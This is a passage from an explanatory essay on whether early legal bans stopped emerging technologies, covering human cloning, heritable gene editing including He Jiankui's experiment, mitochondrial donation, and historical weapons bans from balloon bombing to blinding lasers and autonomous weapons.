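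The following year governments gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The declaration has no legal force. It asks states to outlaw all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life, but governments can disagree about which kinds those are. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005), the states that wanted a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a treaty that everyone would join. Scoop reported that Britain's delegate blamed their "intransigence" for the loss of a convention against reproductive cloning.

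The deadlock also casts doubt on the commission's sunset clause. If Congress had passed a five-year ban in 1997, it would have expired in 2002, between Weldon's two victories in the House. Either side could have refused to renew it except on its own terms, so a ban that nearly everyone supported might have lapsed because of a dispute over cloning embryos for research.

### Did anyone clone a person?

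In early 2001 a fertility specialist and a reproductive physiologist announced that they planned to clone babies within a year. Rudolf Jaenisch and Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, replied in *Don't clone humans* (2001) that at best a few per cent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A lawyer, Bernard Siegel, asked a Florida court to appoint a guardian for her. Nobody produced evidence that she existed, and no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human since.

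Hwang Woo-suk, a celebrated South Korean researcher, reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had taken stem cells from cloned human embryos. He had faked the results, but many experts believed him, so expert opinion was for a while too optimistic about cloning, after being too pessimistic in 1984.

In 2013 a team under Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon used human skin cells to make cloned embryos and derived stem cells from them, which Hwang had falsely claimed to have done. Two other groups did the same with cells from adults in 2014. A cloned human embryo can therefore reach the stage at which it would implant. The best evidence on whether one could become a healthy child comes from monkeys. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had cloned two macaques, the first monkeys cloned by the method used to produce Dolly.

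| Source of the cloned cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udder of an adult sheep (Dolly) | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaque fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Adult macaque | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2, both of which soon died |

Cloning from fetal cells took about 40 embryos and ten surrogates for each macaque. But cloning a living person means starting with that person's cells, and in the comparable row of the table, 22 pregnancies produced no surviving infant. Scientists had cloned more than twenty species of mammal by 2017, yet *A review of transgenic animal techniques and their applications* gives the usual success rate as only 0.5% to 5%, with further deaths in the weeks and months after birth.

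The laws have changed less than the science. A 2004 study of 30 countries, cited by Pattinson and Kind, found that none permitted reproductive cloning and that research cloning was legal or not clearly illegal in 13. Some countries have since loosened their restrictions on research cloning while still banning reproductive cloning. Australia banned both in 2002, then relaxed its ban on research cloning in 2006 after a review. Under the *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* as it now stands, scientists can get a licence to create embryos by means other than fertilisation, but placing a cloned embryo in a woman is still a crime.

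The United States still has no federal law against cloning a child. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told research institutions that anyone who wanted to try would need its permission, and that it would refuse for safety reasons. By The New Atlantis's count in 2015, seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only reproductive cloning. More than half had no law on human cloning.

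### What did research lose?

A ban on cloned babies alone barely hindered science, because no serious laboratory was trying to make one. Bans that also covered research cloning did stop legitimate work. More than thirty countries had outlawed research cloning by 2005, and in the United States it had to rely on private or state money. Narrower rules also restricted research. California put $3 billion into stem cell research but forbade paying women for their eggs beyond expenses. Mitalipov's team had paid egg donors up to $5,000, so publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the team's cells.

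The studies of American stem cell policy that people often cite as evidence of the effects of cloning bans measured the effects of a limit on federal funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Most of those lines came from embryos left over after fertility treatment, and none came from human clones. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared later American and foreign research in this field with trends in similar fields. They estimated in 2012 that American output had fallen 35% to 40% below what they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. After that, scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad largely made it up.

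Bush's stem cell funding policy banned no experiments, but it still held back a young field for two or three years. This suggests that a criminal ban on research could do more damage, especially to scientists without rich universities or foreign partners, though we can't estimate from it how much damage cloning laws did. Nobody could obtain human stem cells by cloning until 2013, partly because the method used up many eggs, so for the first decade the laws blocked work that was mostly failing anyway.

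By then researchers had a substitute. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, in Japan, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. A year later they did the same with human skin cells. The method, called reprogramming, needs no eggs and destroys no embryos, and the cells still match the patient. Wilmut held a British licence to clone human embryos, but in 2007 he decided to pursue reprogramming instead. Reprogramming has not entirely replaced cloning. Philippidis reported in 2016 that reprogrammed cells could not yet produce some tissues, such as cartilage, and that comparing them with cells from clones might show which were better for medicine.

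The wider bans turned out to do little harm, but legislators could not have known that when they voted. In 2001 research cloning looked like the best way to make replacement tissue that a patient's body would accept. If reprogramming adult cells had not worked, the bans might have seriously harmed patients.

The exemption for animal cloning mattered more than it seemed to at the time. Dolly's birth showed that something in an egg can return an adult cell to its earliest state, so biologists had good reason to look for the genes responsible. The NIH paid for much of the research on nuclear transfer in monkeys, which led to Mitalipov's success with human cells. If a 1997 law had banned animal cloning as a precursor to human cloning, it would have delayed both lines of research, and perhaps also the development of induced pluripotent stem cells, the substitute that made the dispute over embryos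 less urgent.

### Why has nobody done it?

Law only partly explains why nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. Mitalipov's laboratory, the first to make cloned human embryos good enough to yield stem cells, was in Oregon, which had no law on cloning. Cloning was not a federal crime, though an American clinic that tried to produce a cloned child would have faced the FDA, whose authority over cloning no court had tested. Clonaid could have worked in any of dozens of countries without a ban. If criminal law had been the main obstacle, someone would probably have succeeded in a place where cloning was not a crime.

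Danger is a bigger reason that nobody is known to have cloned a person. If cloning from adult cells worked as often in humans as it has in macaques, a doctor would need dozens of women willing to become pregnant, would expect most of the pregnancies to fail and could not promise a living child. A clinic that tried would face ruin even where cloning was legal. It would also struggle to hire the skilled embryologists it needed, because virtually all scientists consider human cloning unsafe and unethical. The effects of danger and revulsion are hard to separate, because much of the revulsion is a reaction to the danger.

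Dog cloning is also inefficient, and many people find it distasteful, but companies offer it for about $50,000 because it is legal and enough owners will pay. Buyers accept losses among surrogate dogs that no one would accept among women. There is also much less demand for cloned children. Most infertile couples want a child of their own rather than a copy of one parent, and donated eggs or sperm help many of those who cannot have one. "There's nobody running around saying, 'I can make a fortune by cloning humans,'" the bioethicist Arthur Caplan told Philippidis.

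The laws probably helped a little. They kept respectable clinics and investors away, and they made the scientists' own disapproval official. But e in the earlier model is almost impossible to measure here, because hardly anyone able to clone a child has wanted to. The bans have also never had to hold back a procedure that worked well. Pattinson and Kind expect them to face "considerable political challenge" if cloning ever becomes as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. The American commission's argument from safety would then no longer apply, and governments that wanted to keep their bans would have to rely on the Council of Europe's argument from dignity.

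## Did bans stop heritable gene editing?

Bans on heritable gene editing have faced a harder test than bans on cloning. Many governments banned heritable gene editing before anyone had a precise way to do it. Scientists then invented one, and in 2018 a scientist in China used it to produce children.

### A rule older than the tools

The best-known of these bans is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, which opened for signature in 1997 and to which the 1998 protocol on cloning was added. The text, reproduced by Global Health Rights, allows changes to a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The first condition excludes enhancement, such as making a child taller, and the second excludes intentional inherited changes, even if they would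 spare a family a fatal disease. Because the second condition depends on the aim, it does not prohibit treatments such as chemotherapy, which can damage the DNA in a patient's sperm as a side effect.

European justice ministers proposed a convention in 1990, according to a drafting history by the Council of Europe. That September, American doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy, using a virus that inserted a working gene at more or less random places in a patient's blood cells. Nobody could yet change a chosen letter of DNA in an embryo. In 1984 and 1985, a committee advising the National Institutes of Health had already declined, for the time being, to consider any proposal to alter the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021, *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

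Article 13 names no technique, so it covered later tools without an amendment. The Council of Europe reopened the question, but in June 2021 its bioethics committee decided that the conditions for modifying the article "were not met", according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns against heritable editing. The committee agreed only to clarify a few points, including how the article applies to research. *Drawing a line* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) reports that 29 countries had ratified the convention. Germany and Britain have not, but both ban heritable editing under their own laws.

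### CRISPR reaches the embryo

In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a way to cut DNA at a chosen place with Cas9, an enzyme that bacteria use against viruses. The researcher designs a short strand of RNA that matches the target, and the RNA guides Cas9 to it. Earlier editing tools needed a custom-built protein for each target, whereas almost any molecular biology laboratory could order the RNA for CRISPR.

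Three years later a team led by Huang Junjiu in Guangzhou tried it on human embryos. Fertility clinics had discarded the embryos because they had an extra set of chromosomes and could not have become children. The team tried to edit HBB, the gene responsible for beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. Four of the 54 embryos it tested had taken up the intended sequence.

Huang's experiment broke no rule, but scientists disagreed about whether it should have been done. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected Huang's paper. George Daley, a stem cell biologist at Harvard, pointed out that Huang had kept to the fourteen-day limit on embryo research and had produced useful information about how well editing worked. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, joined a group that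 asked scientists to voluntarily refrain from clinical uses. Edward Lanphier, who chaired an alliance of companies developing gene therapies for existing patients, condemned Huang's work.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". Scientists can try to measure safety, but the organisers did not explain how to tell whether a consensus existed or which society had to reach it.

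### How an edit goes wrong

Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell then repairs the break. Researchers usually supply a template with the corrected sequence and hope that the cell copies it. But the cell may not use the template, or it may delete or add letters as it rejoins the ends. Cas9 can also cut a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome.

Embryos are bad at mending such breaks. In an experiment that Zimmer (2026) described in the *New York Times*, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University fertilised healthy eggs with sperm from men who had a blindness-causing mutation in a gene called EYS. Each embryo had one good copy of the gene and one bad one. Egli's team cut the bad copy, expecting the embryo to repair it using the good one as a guide. Some embryos did, but in about half the repair failed, and some of those lost long stretches of DNA or the whole chromosome. Egli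 called the consequences "absolutely catastrophic". These results came in 2020, two years after He Jiankui had put embryos edited with the same tool into women.

A newer method, base editing, nicks one strand of DNA instead of cutting both, and chemically changes a single letter. Egli's team tried it on two genes, one that affects cholesterol and one that affects fetal haemoglobin, and in June 2026 reported none of the large-scale damage seen with CRISPR. The comparison appeared in *Nature* in September. According to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), early embryos repair single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks much less reliably. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* notes that embryos survived when the team injected the editor as a protein, but stopped developing when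 it injected RNA instead.

Most of the edited embryos were still mosaics, in which some cells carry the change and others don't. This happens when the editor acts after the embryo has begun to copy its DNA or divide. A clinic cannot easily screen mosaics out, because it can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a fifth of an embryo's cells lack the edit and a clinic tests five cells at random, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five will look correct and the embryo will pass. Real samples are less informative than random ones, because the cells come from the part of the embryo that becomes the placenta, and neighbouring cells tend to be alike. Egli's team thinks that editing within five to twelve hours of fertilisation might prevent mosaicism.

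### A patchwork of rules

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, searched for policies in 106 countries and found relevant documents for 96. The policy counts differ sharply between editing an embryo in a laboratory and using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

| Use of edited embryos | Permit | Prohibit | No policy, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
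| Laboratory research | 11 | 23, four of them with exceptions | 62 |
| Starting a pregnancy | 0 | 75, five of them with exceptions | 21 |

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the survey's authors, argues that claims of a policy vacuum are wrong and that so much agreement might make a global accord possible. The agreement is real, but the 75 prohibitions vary greatly in strength. The survey counted guidelines as well as statutes. Japan's guidelines, for example, prohibited returning an edited embryo to a womb but carried no penalty (Science Japan, 2025).

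It can be hard to tell whether a country has a ban, as in South Africa. Section 57 of its National Health Act forbids anyone to manipulate the genetic material of embryos, or to engage in activities such as nuclear transfer, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". The section bans only cloning if that phrase applies to both prohibitions, but it also bans editing if the phrase applies only to the second. Lawyers have argued for both readings. In May 2024 the health department issued research ethics guidelines that discussed the conditions for heritable editing, in a tone that Zou and colleagues describe as more encouraging than other countries use. Critics took the guidelines as permission, but guidelines cannot permit heritable editing if the Act forbids it.

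The US ban is a rider of about 100 words in the annual budget. Normally a trial of a new treatment may begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the agency to spend money even to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. Under the rider, the application counts as never received, so the 30 days never start and a trial would be illegal. An older, separate provision denies federal money to research that destroys embryos.

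The rider looks fragile because it lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill in May 2019, but the full committee restored it the next month. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, says in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that the rider has "held a line" and given people time for a debate, though he doubts that they have used the time well.

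### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, chose a gene called CCR5, which codes for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. Some people, mostly of European descent, inherit two copies of the gene that lack the same 32 letters of DNA, and they rarely catch the virus. He Jiankui wanted to give children a similar resistance.

He recruited eight couples through an HIV support group. In each couple, the man had the virus and the woman did not. One couple later dropped out. The consent form described an AIDS vaccine project. Chinese clinics could not give fertility treatment to HIV carriers, so he arranged for other people to take the men's blood tests, according to investigators in Guangdong province. He and two collaborators also forged ethics documents, as Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* recounts.

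The medical case for the edit was poor, because clinics can already stop an infected father passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The edit could protect the children only against catching the virus later in life. The results were also poor. According to He Jiankui's own data, one of the twin girls born in 2018 had changes in both copies of CCR5 and the other in only one, which would leave her open to infection. Neither girl had the natural 32-letter deletion, so nobody knew how the altered genes would behave. He transferred one embryo even though tests before implantation had shown that it still had a normal copy. A third child was born to another couple. He Jiankui told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that all three children were healthy, but no outsider has examined them.

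He kept the work secret from the public, although several American scientists knew what he was planning. Some of them advised against it, but none raised the alarm. *MIT Technology Review* found the trial's registration documents and broke the story in November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, where he had expected to present the work as a triumph.

Guidelines China issued in 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did, but Zou and colleagues point out that breaking them led to no specific charge or sentence. The prosecutors therefore used Article 336 of the criminal code, which punishes practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. His two collaborators got lighter sentences.

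The specific law came afterwards. A new article in the civil code, passed in May 2020, dealt with research on human genes and embryos. In December China amended Article 336 of its criminal law to make it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos "into human or animal bodies", with a maximum sentence of seven years. The translation appears in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

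### Did the punishment deter anyone?

The guideline failed to deter He Jiankui. He forged an approval, so he knew that he needed one, and he seems to have expected that success would bring him fame rather than prison. That expectation was not absurd, since he faced no defined penalty. The first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, also appalled many people, but one of the scientists responsible later won a Nobel prize.

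China also had a warning when its own scientists became the first to edit human embryos in 2015, three and a half years before the twins' birth became public. The experiment made headlines around the world. In the terms of the earlier model, the government noticed the signs and had enough time to act, but it didn't pass an enforceable ban until two years after the harm. For legislators who plan to wait for a warning, this is more worrying than Britain's nineteen days.

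Since the trial, nobody is known to have produced another edited child. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he had not obtained approval and did not go ahead. The tool was cheap, many clinics had the skills, and at least two scientists wanted to try. So the fact that no more edited children are known to have been born is better evidence of restraint than the absence of cloned children, though the damage that Egli found in 2020 was a second reason to wait.

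Governments responded to He Jiankui's breach by adding penalties. Scientific bodies began to write down the conditions under which someone could do heritable gene editing properly, rather than uniting behind a permanent ban. In the week of the disclosure, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called the risks too great for clinical trials, but also wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

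### A pause or a pathway?

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium. Countries would promise to allow no pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, if it first announced its intentions, consulted others for about two years and judged that its public broadly agreed. Laboratory research would continue throughout.

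Supporters of the technology objected to the delay. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who had made the first stem cells from cloned human embryos, joined colleagues that year in arguing that heritable editing had great potential. Doudna, by contrast, wrote in *Science* in December that moratoria were "no longer strong enough" and that scientists who defied the restrictions should at least lose their funding and their right to publish. She had a point, since He Jiankui had already ignored a prohibition, and a promise between governments would not have stopped him unless those governments also passed laws to enforce it.

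An international commission set up by the American academies and the Royal Society chose to define a pathway to clinical use. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) required national and international oversight to be in place first, and said nobody should attempt clinical use until scientists could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. It limited the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child any other way, and said the edit should produce a version of the gene that is already common and harmless. The commission admitted that it was "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm the edit in every cell of an embryo before implantation. Clinical use therefore did not yet meet the commission's own standard, but the report set out what researchers would need to do to meet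 it.

The conditions may have weakened the norm against heritable editing. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council noticed that expert statements had shifted from calling it impermissible until the risks are known to calling it permissible once they are known. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Opponents see such changes as the start of a slide toward acceptance. But a prohibition based on danger has to end if the danger does, unless its supporters find another reason for it. Metzl, who served on a World Health Organization committee on the subject and opposes a permanent ban, wrote after Egli's latest results that many of the old objections had depended on the tools being imprecise, and that the remaining questions were increasingly social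 and political.

In May 2025 two scientific societies and the alliance that Lanphier had once chaired called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their members develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, so they have a commercial as well as an ethical reason to keep the public from confusing those treatments with heritable editing. They also estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", so the moratorium would end before that research was finished.

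### Companies test the line

Within months, investors were backing people with a much shorter timetable. Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company, Manhattan Project, wanted to do heritable gene editing "in the light, with transparency". Preventive, a public-benefit company, raised $30 million, which Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025) describes as the largest known investment in the field. A third start-up, Bootstrap Bio, advertised its interest in genes for height and intelligence. At a meeting in Berkeley that June, the biologist Max Berry suggested a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use.

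The companies' plans suggest that the laws still constrain them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denied trying to create a baby and described its work as purely preclinical, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. A company would have little reason to look abroad if it thought the American rider was a formality. The search also shows the limit of national bans, since a patient can travel to a country where the procedure is legal and come home pregnant.

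Tie has taken another route with Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States. She launched it after her first company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 over a dispute between its founders. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin's scientists are testing gene repair in cells and that the company wants to show that the benefits for embryos outweigh the risks. Tie points to state "Right to Try" laws as a way past the federal rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. That looks doubtful, because such laws generally give patients access to treatments that have passed a first safety trial, and the rider prevents anyone from lawfully starting one.

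Companies that edited embryos only to prevent disease would seem to have few customers. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disorder can usually have IVF and pick an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to parents certain to pass one on to every embryo. The numbers are higher elsewhere, with perhaps 200 such couples in India for beta thalassaemia and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. At the Berkeley meeting, Berry concluded on a slide that heritable modification "is Only for Enhancement".

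The feasibility of enhancement is also disputed. Hundreds or thousands of genes each slightly influence a trait like intelligence, and Egli doubts that anyone could safely edit more than about five in one embryo. A company might therefore sell the service without being able to deliver the trait, and the parents would not find out for years.

Japan's parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026 against implanting edited embryos, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. China, by contrast, has listed what would have to change before it allowed clinical research, although the 2024 guidelines containing that list still forbid such research and its criminal penalties remain. In American universities, a "gentleman's agreement" had discouraged scientists from editing embryos even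 in the laboratory, but Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, thinks Egli's study may have ended it. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules in the medical journal *JAMA*.

### The cost to other patients

Banning pregnancies from edited embryos has done little visible damage to basic research. Chinese laboratories have used base editing on embryos since 2017, and in June 2026 the University of Cambridge (2026) announced that its scientists had used it to find out what a gene called NANOG does in early development. Japan's new law allows such work if researchers submit their plans for screening. The US Congress's bar on federal funding for embryo research probably matters more, and companies with products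 to sell have partly taken the place of public money. Egli's study relied on a Czech institute, charities and a genetic testing company. The next stage will be supported by Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening and predictions about traits such as height and intelligence.

The bans' clearest unintended harm is to women with mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause blindness, heart failure or death in infancy. In the method that British doctors use, an embryologist fertilises the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replaces the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets almost all its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. The method doesn't edit any genes, but a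 daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable.

British law would have blocked this too. The rule Parliament adopted in 2008, which replaced the emergency law on cloning, lets doctors implant only embryos with unaltered DNA. But Parliament had foreseen mitochondrial donation and let ministers permit it by regulation, with the approval of both Houses. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, the Commons voted for the regulations in February 2015 by 382 to 128. The regulator then licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, and had to approve each patient.

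In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported its first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women who had started the treatment, seven had given birth to eight children, and another was pregnant. The team detected none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies. In the other three it found levels between 5% and 20%, well below the 80% or so at which disease usually appears. All eight were developing normally. One had needed treatment for a heart rhythm problem and high blood fats, and another had seizures that stopped without treatment. Eight young children are too few to prove the method safe, and their levels of faulty DNA could rise as they grow, so the team will keep examining them.

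Women cannot get the treatment in the United States because the FDA interprets the rider as covering it. In 2015 a New York doctor, John Zhang, made an embryo with a related technique and transferred it in Mexico, where the law did not prohibit this. A boy was born in April 2016. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure.

Women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease have nearly 800 births a year in the United States, according to a 2015 estimate. Most of these women would not need a donor's mitochondria, partly because some carry so little faulty DNA that ordinary embryo screening is enough. But even if only one in twenty did, that would be about 40 births a year, several times the number of American births for which, according to the 2019 analysis, editing an embryo might be the only option. The rider may therefore deny mitochondrial donation, which already exists,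 to more families than it denies embryo editing, which it was meant to stop. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts mitochondrial donation, without loosening the ban on editing.

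## Are these cases typical, and why do some early bans last?

The bans on weather warfare, human cloning and heritable gene editing are mostly still in force, and the only confirmed violation is He Jiankui's. These cases may make early bans look more successful than they usually are, because people who look for such bans mostly find the ones that governments adopted and kept. Rejected proposals leave no treaty to find, and few historians write about technologies that nobody built.

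An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 40 alarming technologies, 20 that hardly anyone wants and 20 that many people want. Inventors build one in ten of the unwanted technologies and nine in ten of the wanted ones, whether or not they are banned. Governments find it easier to ban what nobody wants, so they ban ten of the unwanted technologies and only two of the wanted ones. On average, 9.2 of the 12 banned technologies never appear, which is 77%. Of the 28 that stay legal, 10.8 never appear, which is 39%. The bans seem to double the chance that a technology never appears, even though they have no effect.

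If people forget the legal technologies that were never built, they will compare the bans only with technologies that were, which makes the bans look even more effective. To correct for this, we need to look at early bans that failed, proposals that governments turned down, and technologies that people gave up without a law.

### Bans that failed and a ban that never was

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons were too inaccurate to be of much use, but delegates expected better ones soon. By the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, inventors had built aeroplanes. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia had joined the 1899 ban but did not ratify the 1907 one. The 1907 ban is technically still in force, but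 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main powers had bombed enemy cities.

The same conference banned shells designed only to spread poison gas. Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, objected that nobody could yet prove such shells were cruel, because nobody had developed them. Armies used gas on a huge scale from 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspectors. Trabucco, a scholar of military law, attributes that treaty's success to its strong institutions and the taboo around chemical weapons, and contrasts it with the weakly enforced rule against bullets that expand in the body.

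In 1975, soon after the superpowers submitted their identical drafts on weather warfare, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning the development of all new weapons of mass destruction, including kinds nobody had thought of yet. Western governments answered that the proposal was too vague to negotiate or verify, and that they would rather deal with each new weapon once someone could describe it. Soviet diplomats later gave examples, such as weapons that would injure people with very low-frequency sound. The treaty never came about, and no army is known to have fielded a weapon of mass destruction of that kind.

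The talks did produce a narrower proposal in 1979, to ban weapons that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. That treaty failed too, yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned their work on such "death dust", according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. The result was much the same as for weather weapons, which did get a treaty. If Western governments had accepted the Soviet draft, some people would probably now credit it for the absence of sound weapons.

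### Why lasers were easy to ban

A laser can instantly destroy a soldier's retina from a distance. Sweden proposed banning lasers as blinding weapons during the negotiations for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty restricting weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Watts writes that other states refused because they disagreed about whether blinding an enemy caused unnecessary suffering, and because they feared a ban would threaten the lasers their armies used to measure distances and mark targets. Sweden tried again in April and June 1988 and failed both times, according to a memorandum in the ICRC's casebook. A 2019 post on the ICRC's blog reports that governments rejected regulation for almost a decade because they thought blinding lasers belonged to "science fiction".

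They changed their minds once the weapons clearly existed. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two types of laser that could be used to blind people. Watts cites a count of at least ten laser weapon systems under development for the US Army, though these seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical equipment. Campaigners compared the injuries to those of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled a research programme, and in October 1995 governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to the CCW.

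The laser ban was preemptive only in that no army had openly used the weapon. The dispute over whether it could be built had ended by then. The weapon may even have been used already, since American military medical intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war.

The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not prohibit building them, and it allows armies to use other lasers that blind people by accident. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties in July 2024. In 2015 the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote that no party had ever broken the protocol and that no state had used such a laser in war.

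Crootof nevertheless thought the protocol was a bad model for other bans. Human Rights Watch had just recommended it as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's intervention. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied with twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, drawn from her own historical research and Watts's. Seven concern what the weapon does:

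- It is ineffective.
- Armies can achieve the same thing by other means.
- It resembles familiar weapons, and its effects are well understood.
- It is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance.
- No state has made it part of its armed forces.
- It causes injuries beyond what doctors can normally treat.
- It can't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The other five are about law and politics. A ban does better if governments have regulated similar weapons before, the public is alarmed, states are committed, the wording is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

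Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Armies gave up little, because they could still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily or shoot them. Crootof calls the result "morally bizarre", since it is legal to kill a soldier with a laser but not to blind one on purpose. Watts adds that medicine could not repair the damage. But an article in Just Security objected that treatments for blindness were improving, so a ban that relied on the lack of a cure could become obsolete. The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable, so better medicine could narrow the ban without anyone amending it.

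Watts is more cautious about such lists than Crootof's summary suggests. Crootof counts novelty against a ban, whereas Watts found a mixed record. States accepted early limits on bombing, gas and germ weapons, but resisted them for submarines, nuclear weapons and, at first, lasers. Watts's theory also relies on a somewhat ad hoc explanation for poison. He argues that weapons that upset the military order are hard to regulate, but poison has been banned for centuries. His explanation is that poison disrupts politics, through assassination, more than it disrupts battles. He admits that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon itself.

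### Autonomous weapons as a test

Watts and Crootof derived their conditions from the same history the conditions are meant to explain, so a good fit is unsurprising. Autonomous weapons are a fairer test because the outcome was still open. Crootof thought only one of the twelve conditions, public campaigning, favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought states were unlikely to agree to specific rules soon, mainly because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. American officials had cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to keep rainmaking.

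At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

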